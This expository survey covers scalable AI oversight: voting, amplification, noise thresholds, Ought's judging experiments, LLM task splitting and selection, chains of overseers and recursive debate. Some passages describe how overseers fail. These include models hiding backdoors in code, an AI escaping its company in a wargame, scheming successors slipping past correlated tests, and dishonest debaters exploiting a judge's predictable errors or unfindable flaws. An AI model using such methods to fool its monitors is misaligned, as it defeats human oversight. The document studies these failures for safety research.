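Voting on the leaf judgments helps a great deal but doesn't stop the rate of false rejection from growing as the tree gets deeper. To stop that growth, the overseer has to use voting at every level, with three separate teams answering each subquestion. In a tree that splits every claim into four, the rate of false rejection then falls from 5% to 2.9% after one level, 1.0% after two and 0.1% after three. But if the assistants start with an error rate of 10%, the rate of false rejection rises to 10.7%, 12.2% and 15.5%. It falls with depth only if the starting error rate is below about 9.2%.

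Voting at every level also requires many more leaf judgments, because each level multiplies their number by twelve instead of four. A tree of depth three needs 1,728 instead of 64.

### When the voters share their errors

All of these gains depend on the assistants making errors independently. Suppose three assistants are each wrong 10% of the time, but 30% of the time they all take their answer from the same source, so they are right or wrong together. The majority is then wrong about 5% of the time (0.7 × 2.8% + 0.3 × 10%), compared with 2.8% for independent votes. Adding more voters can't bring this below 3%, because they use the shared source too.

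An assistant may also be much worse at some questions than at others. On questions it gets wrong 60% of the time, taking the majority of three votes raises the error rate to about 65%, and taking the majority of nine raises it to 73%. In the extreme case, a blind spot, the assistant gets a kind of question wrong nearly every time, so asking again is useless.

An average error rate can hide such questions. For example, an assistant might be wrong 5% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 60% of the time on the tenth, for an average of 10.5%. If every question were equally hard, three votes would reduce this to 3.1%, but here they reduce it only to 7.1%. Five votes bring it to 6.9%, after which more deliberation makes the overseer less accurate. Nine votes raise the error rate to 7.3%, and with very many votes it approaches 10%, because the majority is then wrong on every hard question.

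Correlated errors therefore limit the damage from requiring every part to hold, but they also remove the benefit of taking a vote. Their effect depends as much on which judgments share errors as on how many do. The table below shows how often the overseer rejects a true claim with four parts when each part gets three votes and each assistant is wrong 5% of the time.

| | Voters on the same part err independently | Voters on the same part err together |
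|---|---|---|
| Errors on different parts are independent | 2.9% | 18.5% |
| Errors on different parts coincide | 0.7% | 5% |

The worst combination is easy to produce. It occurs when each claim in the councillor's water report rests on a single document and all three assistants assigned to that claim read it. Errors in different documents then add up, and voting corrects none of them. In the lower left corner, each assistant uses a different source for the whole report, so one bad source affects only one vote on each part.

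Copies of a single model, given the same question and documents, differ only through randomness in how the model generates answers. That may be enough to correct occasional slips, but it doesn't correct anything the model has learned wrongly.

### Agreeing on a good answer

Christiano's voting scheme must handle questions with many acceptable answers. Three copies of the assistant talk for a while, and each proposes an action. All three then state which proposals they approve of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most approval.

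Two of the three copies are rarely adversarial at once, so the important case is a single bad copy among three. With ε = 1%, this happens about 3% of the time. If the system chose one of the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be 1%, the same as for a single copy. The scheme helps only if the two good copies can recognise a good proposal better than chance. If they let the bad one win only a tenth of the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

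Recognising a good proposal can be impossible. Christiano imagined copies of an assistant picking at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Two copies that pick good answers will usually pick different ones, and if they can't tell that both are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because correct assistants always give the same answer.

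Plans with several steps are harder still. If three engineers each have a different plan for replacing the town's pipes, choosing the first step from one plan makes the town depend on the engineer who knows the rest of it, because the other two can't take over if that engineer fails. Christiano proposed that the copies develop a shared plan that any of them could continue, but he did not show that they can always develop one.

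He also assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities. Suppose instead that each copy is a malicious superintelligence with probability ε and a friendly human otherwise. One superintelligence would probably dominate a discussion with two humans. The chance that at least one of three copies is malicious is nearly 3ε, so consulting three copies could make failure nearly three times as likely as trusting one.

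Voting also takes time. The copies must spend part of the day arguing about each other's proposals, which leaves them less time to think about their own. Christiano expressed the trade-off in four quantities. A round of capability amplification adds ability Δ′ and makes failure R′ times as common. A round of reliability amplification removes ability Δ and makes failure R times rarer. Alternating them can improve both ability and reliability if

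Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If a round of amplification makes failures ten times as common and a round of voting makes them a third as common, it takes about 2.1 rounds of voting to offset the failures added by one round of amplification. The method then makes progress only if a round of amplification adds more than 2.1 times the ability that a round of voting removes. Christiano considered this quite plausible but far from certain.

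The prospects are better if failures start out rare and the good copies always agree, because voting then roughly squares the failure rate. In the earlier example, a team makes ten calls and fails if any one of them fails. If each call fails 0.1% of the time, the team fails 1% of the time, and a majority vote of three such teams fails 0.03% of the time. If each call fails 1% of the time, the team fails 9.6% of the time and the majority vote 2.6%, which is worse than a single call. Voting offsets the failures added by making ten calls when each call fails about 0.35% of the time.

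### Von Neumann's unreliable components

The idea that redundancy works only below a certain error rate is much older than AI safety. In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (printed in 1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes misfire.

Von Neumann's first example was a memory loop that repeats a signal. If the loop flips the signal with probability ε on each cycle, the chance that it holds the right value after s cycles is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε = 1%, this is 91% after ten cycles and 57% after a hundred. He stressed that accumulated errors make the output irrelevant more than false, since it ends up no better than a coin toss.

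His remedy was a component with three inputs that outputs whatever the majority of them say. This component also misfires with probability ε. If the inputs are wrong with probability η, independently, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When ε is below 1/6 and the error rate starts below one half, repeating the step over many layers brings the error rate to a fixed level slightly above ε. For components that misfire 10% of the time, that level is 14.6%. When ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate approaches 50% from any starting point.

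Preserving a signal is easier than computing with it, because a step that combines different signals adds errors instead of removing them. Von Neumann therefore followed each computation step with a correction step, and proved that this works if ε, the probability that a component fails, is below 0.73%. With ε at 0.41%, the final error rate stays at 2%. However, his construction tripled the number of components for each extra level of depth, and he called it impractical. He then developed a method that carries each signal on a large bundle of wires, with some components computing and others restoring agreement within the bundle. Christiano follows a similar pattern by alternating capability amplification with reliability amplification.

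### Exact limits on noise

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, later found the exact noise limit for formulas, in which each component's output feeds only one other, so the whole forms a tree. They proved that components with three inputs must each have an error rate below 1/6. Under that limit, any function of yes-or-no inputs can be computed by some formula whose error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, however deep the formula is.

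Their argument for the upper limit depends on how far inputs are from the output. A tree of three-input components has at most 3^(L−1) places for inputs within L − 1 layers of the output. If the answer depends on more facts than that, at least one fact must enter L or more layers away and pass through the noise of every layer in between. At noise levels of 1/6 or more, no arrangement preserves that fact better than majority voting, which eventually loses it. With components that err 20% of the time, the error rate is 20% after one layer and 35% after five.

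The limit depends on how many inputs each component has. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper with the same title, proved that it is (3 − √7)/4, or 8.9%, for trees built from NAND gates, two-input components that output "no" only if both inputs are "yes". *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, by Unger, showed that no other choice of two-input components tolerates more noise. For larger odd numbers of inputs, Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact formula, which gives 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) shows that signals with more than two possible values can withstand more noise than yes-or-no signals.

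Some of these limits hold only if the error rate is known precisely. Hajek and Weller describe their components as "reliably unreliable", because the proof relies on errors that partly cancel. If the components might be better than expected, the proven safe error rate for three inputs is only 8.4%. Evans and Pippenger note that their own constructions may give more wrong answers on certain inputs when the components become more reliable.

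Nobody has derived a limit of this kind for an amplified overseer, and the figure of 1/6 does not apply directly, because in these theorems the components that count the votes are as noisy as all the others. A computer can count "yes" and "no" answers almost without error, and then enough independent votes can correct any error rate below 50%. The limits are more relevant where a fallible judge combines the answers, for instance by deciding whether three written answers agree or whether four subclaims support a conclusion.

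Von Neumann's assumption that components fail independently is a bigger obstacle. He remarked that it would be much more realistic to let errors depend on one another and on the state of the whole machine. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on chance, by converting any formula into a larger one that still gives the right answer if fewer than about a tenth of the components on each path from input to output fail. But the guarantee covers only short circuits, in which a component passes on one of its inputs unchanged, and an assistant can make many other kinds of mistakes.

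### Inputs that make every copy fail

Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. A vote among copies of an assistant doesn't help against such an input, because every copy fails on it. He measured security by how hard it is to find a bad input, because even a very rare one is dangerous if an attacker can find it easily.

Larger trees also contain more of these inputs by accident. If one question in a thousand falls into a blind spot, a tree with 64 leaf judgments has a 6% chance of including at least one, and a tree with 1,024 has a 64% chance.

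Christiano's proposed defence, meta-execution, prevents any single copy from seeing the whole input. He imagined an assistant that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, separate copies would each handle one word, and other copies would work out the meaning by asking them questions. Perhaps no copy would then ever see the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get some copy to produce the phrase itself, even though the copies vary their wording at random.

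Christiano hoped that the same approach would work for arguments that persuade people without being sound. A copy would consider abstract questions, such as whether a conclusion x follows from premises a and b, without reading the whole argument, while other copies examined what x, a and b stand for. An argument could still get through if it seemed convincing at every level of examination. He found it hard to construct a plausible example of a wrong argument that would do so, and wasn't sure that being persuaded by one would count as a failure.

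However, a system of small, harmless steps can in principle carry out any computation, including one that an attacker has written into the input. Christiano later added that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a more hopeful view of amplification in general. It argues that an assistant consulting copies of itself has a reason to avoid questions that are likely to make them fail, whereas an attacker would look for those questions. This incentive protects only against failures that the assistant can anticipate.

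### Judging arguments one step at a time

Researchers can test whether people can judge small pieces of an argument separately without using any AI. Ought (2020), a research organisation, did so using film reviews by Roger Ebert. Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, said its purpose was to learn whether iterated amplification, debate and related methods are viable.

For each review, an expert read the whole text and wrote a true or a false claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure which it was. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a case for it from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Other participants, who hadn't seen the review, each judged how likely a single step was to hold. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim and had to assume that the subclaims were true.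 The claim passed only if every step passed.

The study used 51 reviews, with three versions of each claim. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0, the claim with quotations at depth 1, and the claim with subclaims and quotations for each subclaim at depth 2. The depth-2 version had 4.2 steps on average. The analysis uses 2,722 judgments.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
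| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Judges with no evidence were guessing, so the quotations clearly helped. The difference between depth 1 and depth 2 is too small to show anything, as Ought acknowledges, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read. After seeing the data, the researchers also chose separate rules for combining judgments at each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. That choice partly explains the large number of false rejections.

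The best rule at depth 2 was close to a veto. It took nearly the lowest of the judges' estimates for each step and rejected the claim if this was below 23% for any step. Using the median estimate with a threshold of 75% gave an accuracy of only 55%. Most judges tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. The near-veto let one sceptic stop a false claim that most judges believed, an error that adding more judges would not have removed.

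To study the mistakes, the researchers used a more lenient rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could mean teenagers. Other parts of the review showed that they were older and that one had finished college. But these clues were scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

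The subclaims for another false claim established that a reviewer was excited to see a banned film spread, but not that the reviewer was glad about its political statement in particular. The second expert could answer only with quotations from the review, and none of them stated this gap in the argument.

Missing context also caused false rejections. In six of the twelve, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. One reviewer showed approval of a film by spending a whole paragraph describing the insults its heroine puts up with, and no single sentence of that paragraph would convince a judge that the review was favourable. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the evidence also contributed to eight of the twelve false rejections.

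Beth Barnes told Filan about a similar problem in experiments where people debated physics questions. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus the air in another. Each part looked reasonable to a judge who saw only that part.

Everyone who judges a step shares errors of this kind, because they all see the same extract and lack the same context. Ought proposed larger trees with simpler steps, and rebuttals that can make their own claims instead of only quoting. Simpler steps should reduce mistakes that come from complexity. But if each judge also sees a smaller share of the text, the rebuttals will have to supply more of the missing context.

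## Language models that split tasks, vote and oversee one another

Ought's trees had about four steps each, and people made every judgment. Language models make much larger trees practical, including one with more than a million steps. They also make it easy to ask the same question repeatedly, so researchers can measure how much repetition helps.

### Producing a good answer and recognising it

The simplest way to amplify a model is to let it attempt a task several times and have a selector pick one of the attempts. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, distinguish two conditions for this to work. Coverage means that at least one attempt is good, and identifiability means that the selector can tell good attempts from bad ones better than chance.

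Their main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The model reads a bug report and writes a patch, which counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one patch was correct for 79.0% of the tasks. The selector, which had no access to the hidden tests, chose a correct patch for 76.4%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points out of the 12 possible with perfect selection.

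The selector consisted of further calls to the same small model. Five critics judged whether each patch would fix the fault, and the system dropped any patch that none of them approved. The model then compared the remaining patches in pairs, once in each order, and a patch won only if the model chose it both times. The patch with the most wins became the answer.

The system still failed on 118 tasks, and for 105 of these none of the eight attempts was correct. A perfect selector could have solved only the other 13. Eight more attempts per task produced a correct answer for just one more task, raising coverage to 79.2%. The remaining 104 may be blind spots, though sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish a task the model never solves from one it solves very rarely.

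More attempts cannot help a selector identify the bad answer if the attempts look the same whichever answer is bad. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a case much like Christiano's 99 good answers and one bad one. The selector needs other information, such as a test result or a document.

One experiment varied only what the judges could read. It used a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and these covered 79.2% of the tasks. When the judges could read only the patches, they were right in about 54% of comparisons between a correct patch and an incorrect one, and the selector solved 67.0% of the tasks. When they could also read the rest of the program's code, they were right in 59% of comparisons, and the selector solved 69.6% of the tasks.

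### How errors add up over many steps

Sunkaraneni and colleagues extend the analysis to tasks with up to L steps. At each step the model proposes k possible actions, m critics examine each one, and judges compare every surviving pair r times. The probability that the whole task fails is at most

L × [B + R + k² e^(−βm − 2rσ²)]

where:

- B is the chance that the step falls in a blind spot, so that the model would never propose a good action however often it tried
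- R is the chance that the model could propose a good action but doesn't happen to do so in k attempts
- the last term limits the chance that the selector picks a bad action when a good one is available. In it, β is the chance that a critic rejects a bad action, and σ is how far the accuracy of a single comparison exceeds 50%.

More attempts reduce R and more judging reduces the last term, but neither affects B. Suppose there are eight proposed actions and no critics. If comparisons are right 60% of the time, the formula requires 439 comparisons of each pair to guarantee a selection error below 1% at one step. If they are right 90% of the time, 29 are enough. At 60% accuracy, the same guarantee over a hundred steps takes about 230 more comparisons per pair at each step. But if each step has a 0.1% chance of falling in a blind spot, those chances add up to 10% over the hundred steps, and more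 judging does not reduce them.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so actual failures may be much rarer. It allows errors at different steps to depend on one another, but it assumes that repeated comparisons of the same pair are independent. The SWE-bench results give some reason to doubt that assumption. With no critics, the selector solved 75.5% of the tasks using one comparison per pair, 76.2% using three or five, and 75.9% using fifteen. If every comparison had been independent and better than chance, fifteen should have brought the figure closer to 79%. On some pairs, the judges probably preferred the wrong patch most of the time, so repeating the comparison tended to produce the same mistake. The drop between five comparisons and fifteen is only one or two tasks, too few to count as depth pathology.

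A reliable test of finished answers may not help with the steps in between. For example, anyone can check a completed crossword, but it can be hard to tell whether a half-filled grid has a solution. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that some problems have this property. Their experiments mostly involved choosing among finished answers, so they provide little evidence about how errors build up along a chain of steps.

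### When the selector makes things worse

On CommonGen, a writing task scored on whether the text includes every required concept, the model's first attempt succeeded 80.5% of the time. Adding the selector reduced this to 73.0%. The critics alone scored 80.7%, but the pairwise comparisons alone scored 72.7%. The judges were comparing the texts on something other than what the task measured. For example, a judge who likes elegant sentences might prefer a text that is missing a required concept. Extra attempts can then make the results worse, because they give the selector more chances to find a wrong answer that it prefers.

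A weak selector can also do worse than a simple rule. When the selector chose among patches written by Gemma-4-31B, the chosen patches solved 61.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. Always taking the first patch would have solved 61.8%, and always taking the shortest would have solved 62.8%.

Coarse scores also produced ties, as in Pearl's game. On GSM-Plus, a set of maths problems, critics scored each answer separately. With two candidate answers, they gave both the same score on 56% of the problems. With eight, two or more answers shared the top score on 93%. Choosing among eight candidates by the critics' scores alone solved 62.8% of the problems, although 83.6% had a correct answer among the candidates. Comparing the answers in pairs raised the share solved to 75.5%.

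This judging may be unnecessary where an exact check exists. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the selector raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%, but an ordinary program that checks plans did equally well with a fraction of the compute.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that very deep splitting can work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to solve the whole puzzle at once usually succeeded with up to five or six disks. With more disks, they failed almost every time.

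Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. The call received the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for finding the next one. It returned a move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

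p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong. Without voting, it would have practically no chance of completing a million moves correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would still leave a 65% chance of at least one error, but requiring a lead of three reduces this to about 0.1%. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

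The models had to vote on every move. Two attempts at a long sequence rarely match exactly, so the expected computation needed to vote on whole sequences grows exponentially with their length.

Several features of the task made this result possible:

- The researchers supplied the procedure, so no call had to decide how to split the puzzle.
- The position and the previous move contained everything that the next call needed to know.
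- Each step had one right answer, and a program could count identical answers.
- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one, and the error rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks.
- Errors were nearly independent. When the model went through the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got none of them wrong both times.

Even so, the researchers had to work to keep the errors independent. They noticed that the model was wrong about 10% of the time when its answers were very long, and that badly formatted answers also tended to be wrong, so the system discarded both kinds and asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

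One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Two of these answers chose the same illegal move but wrote down different positions after it, so the system counted them as votes for different answers. On a yes-or-no question, they would have counted as votes for the same answer. If the model had made this mistake more often than not, and always in the same form, requiring a larger lead would have made the wrong answer more certain to win, and one such error among the million steps would have ruined the solution.

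*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) connects this result to a mathematical theory in which cross-checking keeps errors from building up with depth, but calls the match structural rather than exact. The theory describes agents whose answers sometimes go missing, not debates in which agents can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

An overseer usually has to work out how to split a question as well as answer the parts. Meyerson and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having a model propose ways to split multiplication problems and vote on them. With enough votes, the system always multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly, and it was right about 95% of the time with six-digit numbers. These problems have exact answers, and the researchers leave more open-ended work to later studies.

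### Splitting a question and losing its purpose

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting tasks into tiny steps could make AI systems safer, because each model call receives little information and has little influence. But a judge who sees only a small part of a task may not know what to look for. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study that Shi and colleagues later built on, found signs of this problem.

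In that study, people answered the subtasks on which the model, GPT-5-mini, had rated its own confidence below 0.8, and the model combined all the subtask answers into a final answer. The researchers tested this on items where the model had been least confident. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required searching, by 25 on questions about long texts, and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Accuracy didn't rise on three sets of items about detecting deception.

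The researchers' explanation is that the subtasks were to determine what a conversation was about, not whether the AI taking part was being deceptive. Suppose the town councillor suspects that the surveyors are hiding something. Assistants could check all sixteen claims in the water report correctly without anyone asking why there were no samples from the oldest street. Voting wouldn't help, because every answer would already be right. Minimax can't fail this way, because the rules of a game guarantee that the values of the next positions determine the value of the current one, whereas the answers to an overseer's subquestions may not determine the answer to the original question.

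The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers present it only as a presumption, and they used just the tenth of the items in each deception set on which the model was least confident, or about ten items per set. But people clearly had some ability that the splitting could have used, since unaided people were right 83.3% of the time on the full test portion of one deception set, slightly more often than the model.

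Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model first states the overall objective and then explains why each subtask matters, which should keep the purpose in view. But on questions that the model Gemini got wrong, people were right 21.8% of the time with subtasks prepared by Gemini, compared with 36.2% unaided. On questions that Gemini got right, people were 11.5 percentage points more accurate with the subtasks, so their overall accuracy still rose slightly.

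By these figures, unaided people could have corrected Gemini on about 13% of all questions, but people working with the subtasks could have done so on only about 8%. This may be partly because the method left them little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. Help that raises a judge's average accuracy can therefore make the judge less useful as a check on the model that provides the help.

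### Chains of overseers

Another way to go deeper is to use a chain of models. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each link in such a chain as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that is trying to defeat it. They give both players ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

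1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Every overseer in the chain has to win, so Engels and colleagues multiply these probabilities together.

Suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the trusted one in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game. Suppose also that the game favours the overseer by 600 points when the two sides are equally able. Dividing the 800 points into equal steps gives these results:

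| Steps | Ability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 5 | 160 | 93% | 68% |
| 10 | 80 | 95% | 61% |
| 20 | 40 | 96% | 46% |

Smaller steps make each game easier but add more games, and the chain does best with four or five steps. Beyond that, the chance of success at each step improves too slowly to make up for the extra steps. Even an overseer as able as its opponent would lose 3% of the time, so a long enough chain would almost always fail. Engels and colleagues also show that, with these equal rates of improvement, a single step is best if the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent, because it would be at least as likely to lose each additional game as to win it.

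To get realistic ratings, they had language models play four games against one another. The estimates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret opponent in a group by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
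| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so larger gaps called for more steps. In Backdoor Code, where the opponents gained more, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for larger ones. Stronger opponents produced a working fault more often but were no better at hiding it.

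Engels and colleagues measured only single games and calculated the results for chains. They warn that in a real chain, one step could affect the next, making errors compound or shrink. They also had to instruct the models to act as opponents, and such models may behave differently from one that has learned to deceive.

### What shared errors do to a chain

Multiplying the success rates assumes that successive overseers fail independently. In the four-step example, where each step succeeds 91% of the time, the chain succeeds 68% of the time if failures are independent and 91% of the time if they always coincide. No form of dependence could bring the figure below 64%, because four failure rates of about 9% add up to only 36%. If failures always coincided, adding steps would also not lower the success rate, and a twenty-step chain would succeed 96% of the time.

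So shared errors help a chain as long as they don't change how often each step succeeds. But they probably do change it, because an overseer may share errors with the model it is checking as well as with other overseers. Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes the two models in each game more alike, and the rating formula accounts only for their abilities. If this similarity reduced success at each step in the ten-step chain from 95% to 90%, success for the whole chain would fall from 61% to 35%.

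*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models undermines oversight. One of its AI judges, a version of Gemma 2, assessed 38 models, five of them also from the Gemma 2 family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines errors across hundreds of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many of these models are adaptations of the same few originals, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so a committee of ten models with different names could be much less varied than it looks.

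Shi and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini, which is large in practical terms. If two judges with that overlap were each wrong about 35% of questions, the second would get only 26% of the first one's mistakes right. It would get 38% of them right with the overlap of 0.41 between people and models, and 65% if their errors were independent. Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, and successive models from one company might overlap more, especially if they share training data.

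Shared errors also affect how much an overseer can learn from several checks of the same model. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents research whether their successors are safe. Agent 0 helps produce evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. At each link, someone has to combine many studies into a single estimate of the risk. As with the ten papers in their earlier example, this estimate could be badly overconfident even if every study is sound. The agents may share weights, training data and training methods, and the people who review their work also share biases.

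Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming. Three tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time, and none raises false alarms. If all three find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If the tests always miss the same models, the chance falls only to about 2.2%, which is more than twenty times as high.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the new model that it was being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. If all the agents have the same habit, a hundred tests could all be worthless.

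As with votes on the parts of a claim, the worst case is a chain in which reviewers at the same link err together but different links err independently. Suppose a chain has four links with three reviewers at each, every reviewer misses a serious flaw 20% of the time, and a link fails only if all three miss it. In the worst case the chain fails 59% of the time, compared with about 3% if all the errors are independent and 20% if all twelve reviewers always err together. Engels and colleagues' calculation has one overseer at each link, so it leaves out the shared errors within a link that raise the failure rate most in this example.

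In most sciences, later work can correct a mistaken conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the correction would come in time here, because a company might deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the error. Under the plan they describe, that model would also help assess its successor.

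## Recursive debate and flaws that nobody can find

The overseers in these chains have to notice errors on their own. Debate gives that job to a second AI, which wins by pointing errors out. In recursive debate, one AI splits its claim into parts and the other picks a part to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed part until only a small claim is left for a judge to settle.

This is a minimax search over the judge's verdicts. The defender tries to reach a final claim the judge will accept, and the opponent tries to reach one the judge will reject.

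### Why perfect debaters need only a weak judge

Irving and colleagues worked out how much a judge could settle if both debaters played perfectly. They modelled the judge as a fast algorithm, H, which reads the question q and whatever the debaters have said. Each extra statement lets the same judge settle harder questions:

- H(q) = yes. The judge answers alone, so the answer has to be easy to find.
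- There is an x such that H(q, x) = yes. One AI supplies x, so the answer only has to be easy to check.
- There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes. An opponent now looks for a reply y that defeats x.

"There is" corresponds to the maximum in minimax, and "for every" corresponds to the minimum. If longer questions can have longer debates, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size, with no limit on time.

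Suppose a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. Alice states the total and how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

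The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to a wrong one. If the computation has a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it.

In both cases the outcome depends on the final check, and the proofs assume that the judge gets it right. Suppose the judge mistakes just one number below a trillion for a prime, and Alice knows which. Alice can overstate the total by one and, at every split, put the extra prime in the half that contains this number. That half's count is then the only false one Bob can dispute, and disputing it each time leads the debate to this number, where the judge sides with Alice.

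### Debaters who can predict the judge's mistakes

A simple calculation shows how much this kind of knowledge is worth. Suppose a true claim has three parts, all of which must hold, and the judge misjudges each part 5% of the time, independently. An opponent who knows which part the judge will misjudge wins whenever there is one, which has probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. An opponent who cannot predict the judge's errors has to pick a part blindly and wins 5% of the time. Splitting each part into three again widens the gap:

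| Levels of splitting | Possible final claims | Opponent knows the judge's errors | Opponent cannot predict them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 14.3% | 5% |
| 2 | 9 | 37.0% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 75.0% | 5% |

When an overseer has assistants check every part, false rejections build up. A debate avoids this if the errors are unpredictable, because the judge checks only one part. If the opponent can predict the errors, false rejections build up just as much as before.

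The table assumes that the defender has only one argument for each part. If an honest defender has three good arguments for each part and knows which ones the judge will accept, the opponent wins only when the judge would reject all three arguments for some part, which happens 0.04% of the time. But a dishonest defender also benefits from having more arguments. If it has three bad arguments for a false part, the chance that the judge would accept at least one is again 14.3%. As in game search, the effect of depth depends on how many good replies each side has.

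These figures are inferred from minimax and are not a result about real debates. They suggest that a judge's occasional mistakes matter less than its habits, because AIs that train against the same judge can learn its habits. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists good human input and preventing arguments whose flaws nobody can find as separate requirements.

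### One flaw in a thousand steps

Arguments with flaws that nobody can find would be a problem even with a perfect judge, because the debaters have limits too. The proof about PSPACE assumes that Bob can always tell which half of a count is wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on how people can supervise AIs should centre on learning, though it calls it tempting to conclude from the proof that people could supervise AIs on any problem in PSPACE.

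In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe having people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

The simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. At least one of these statements must be false. To know which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

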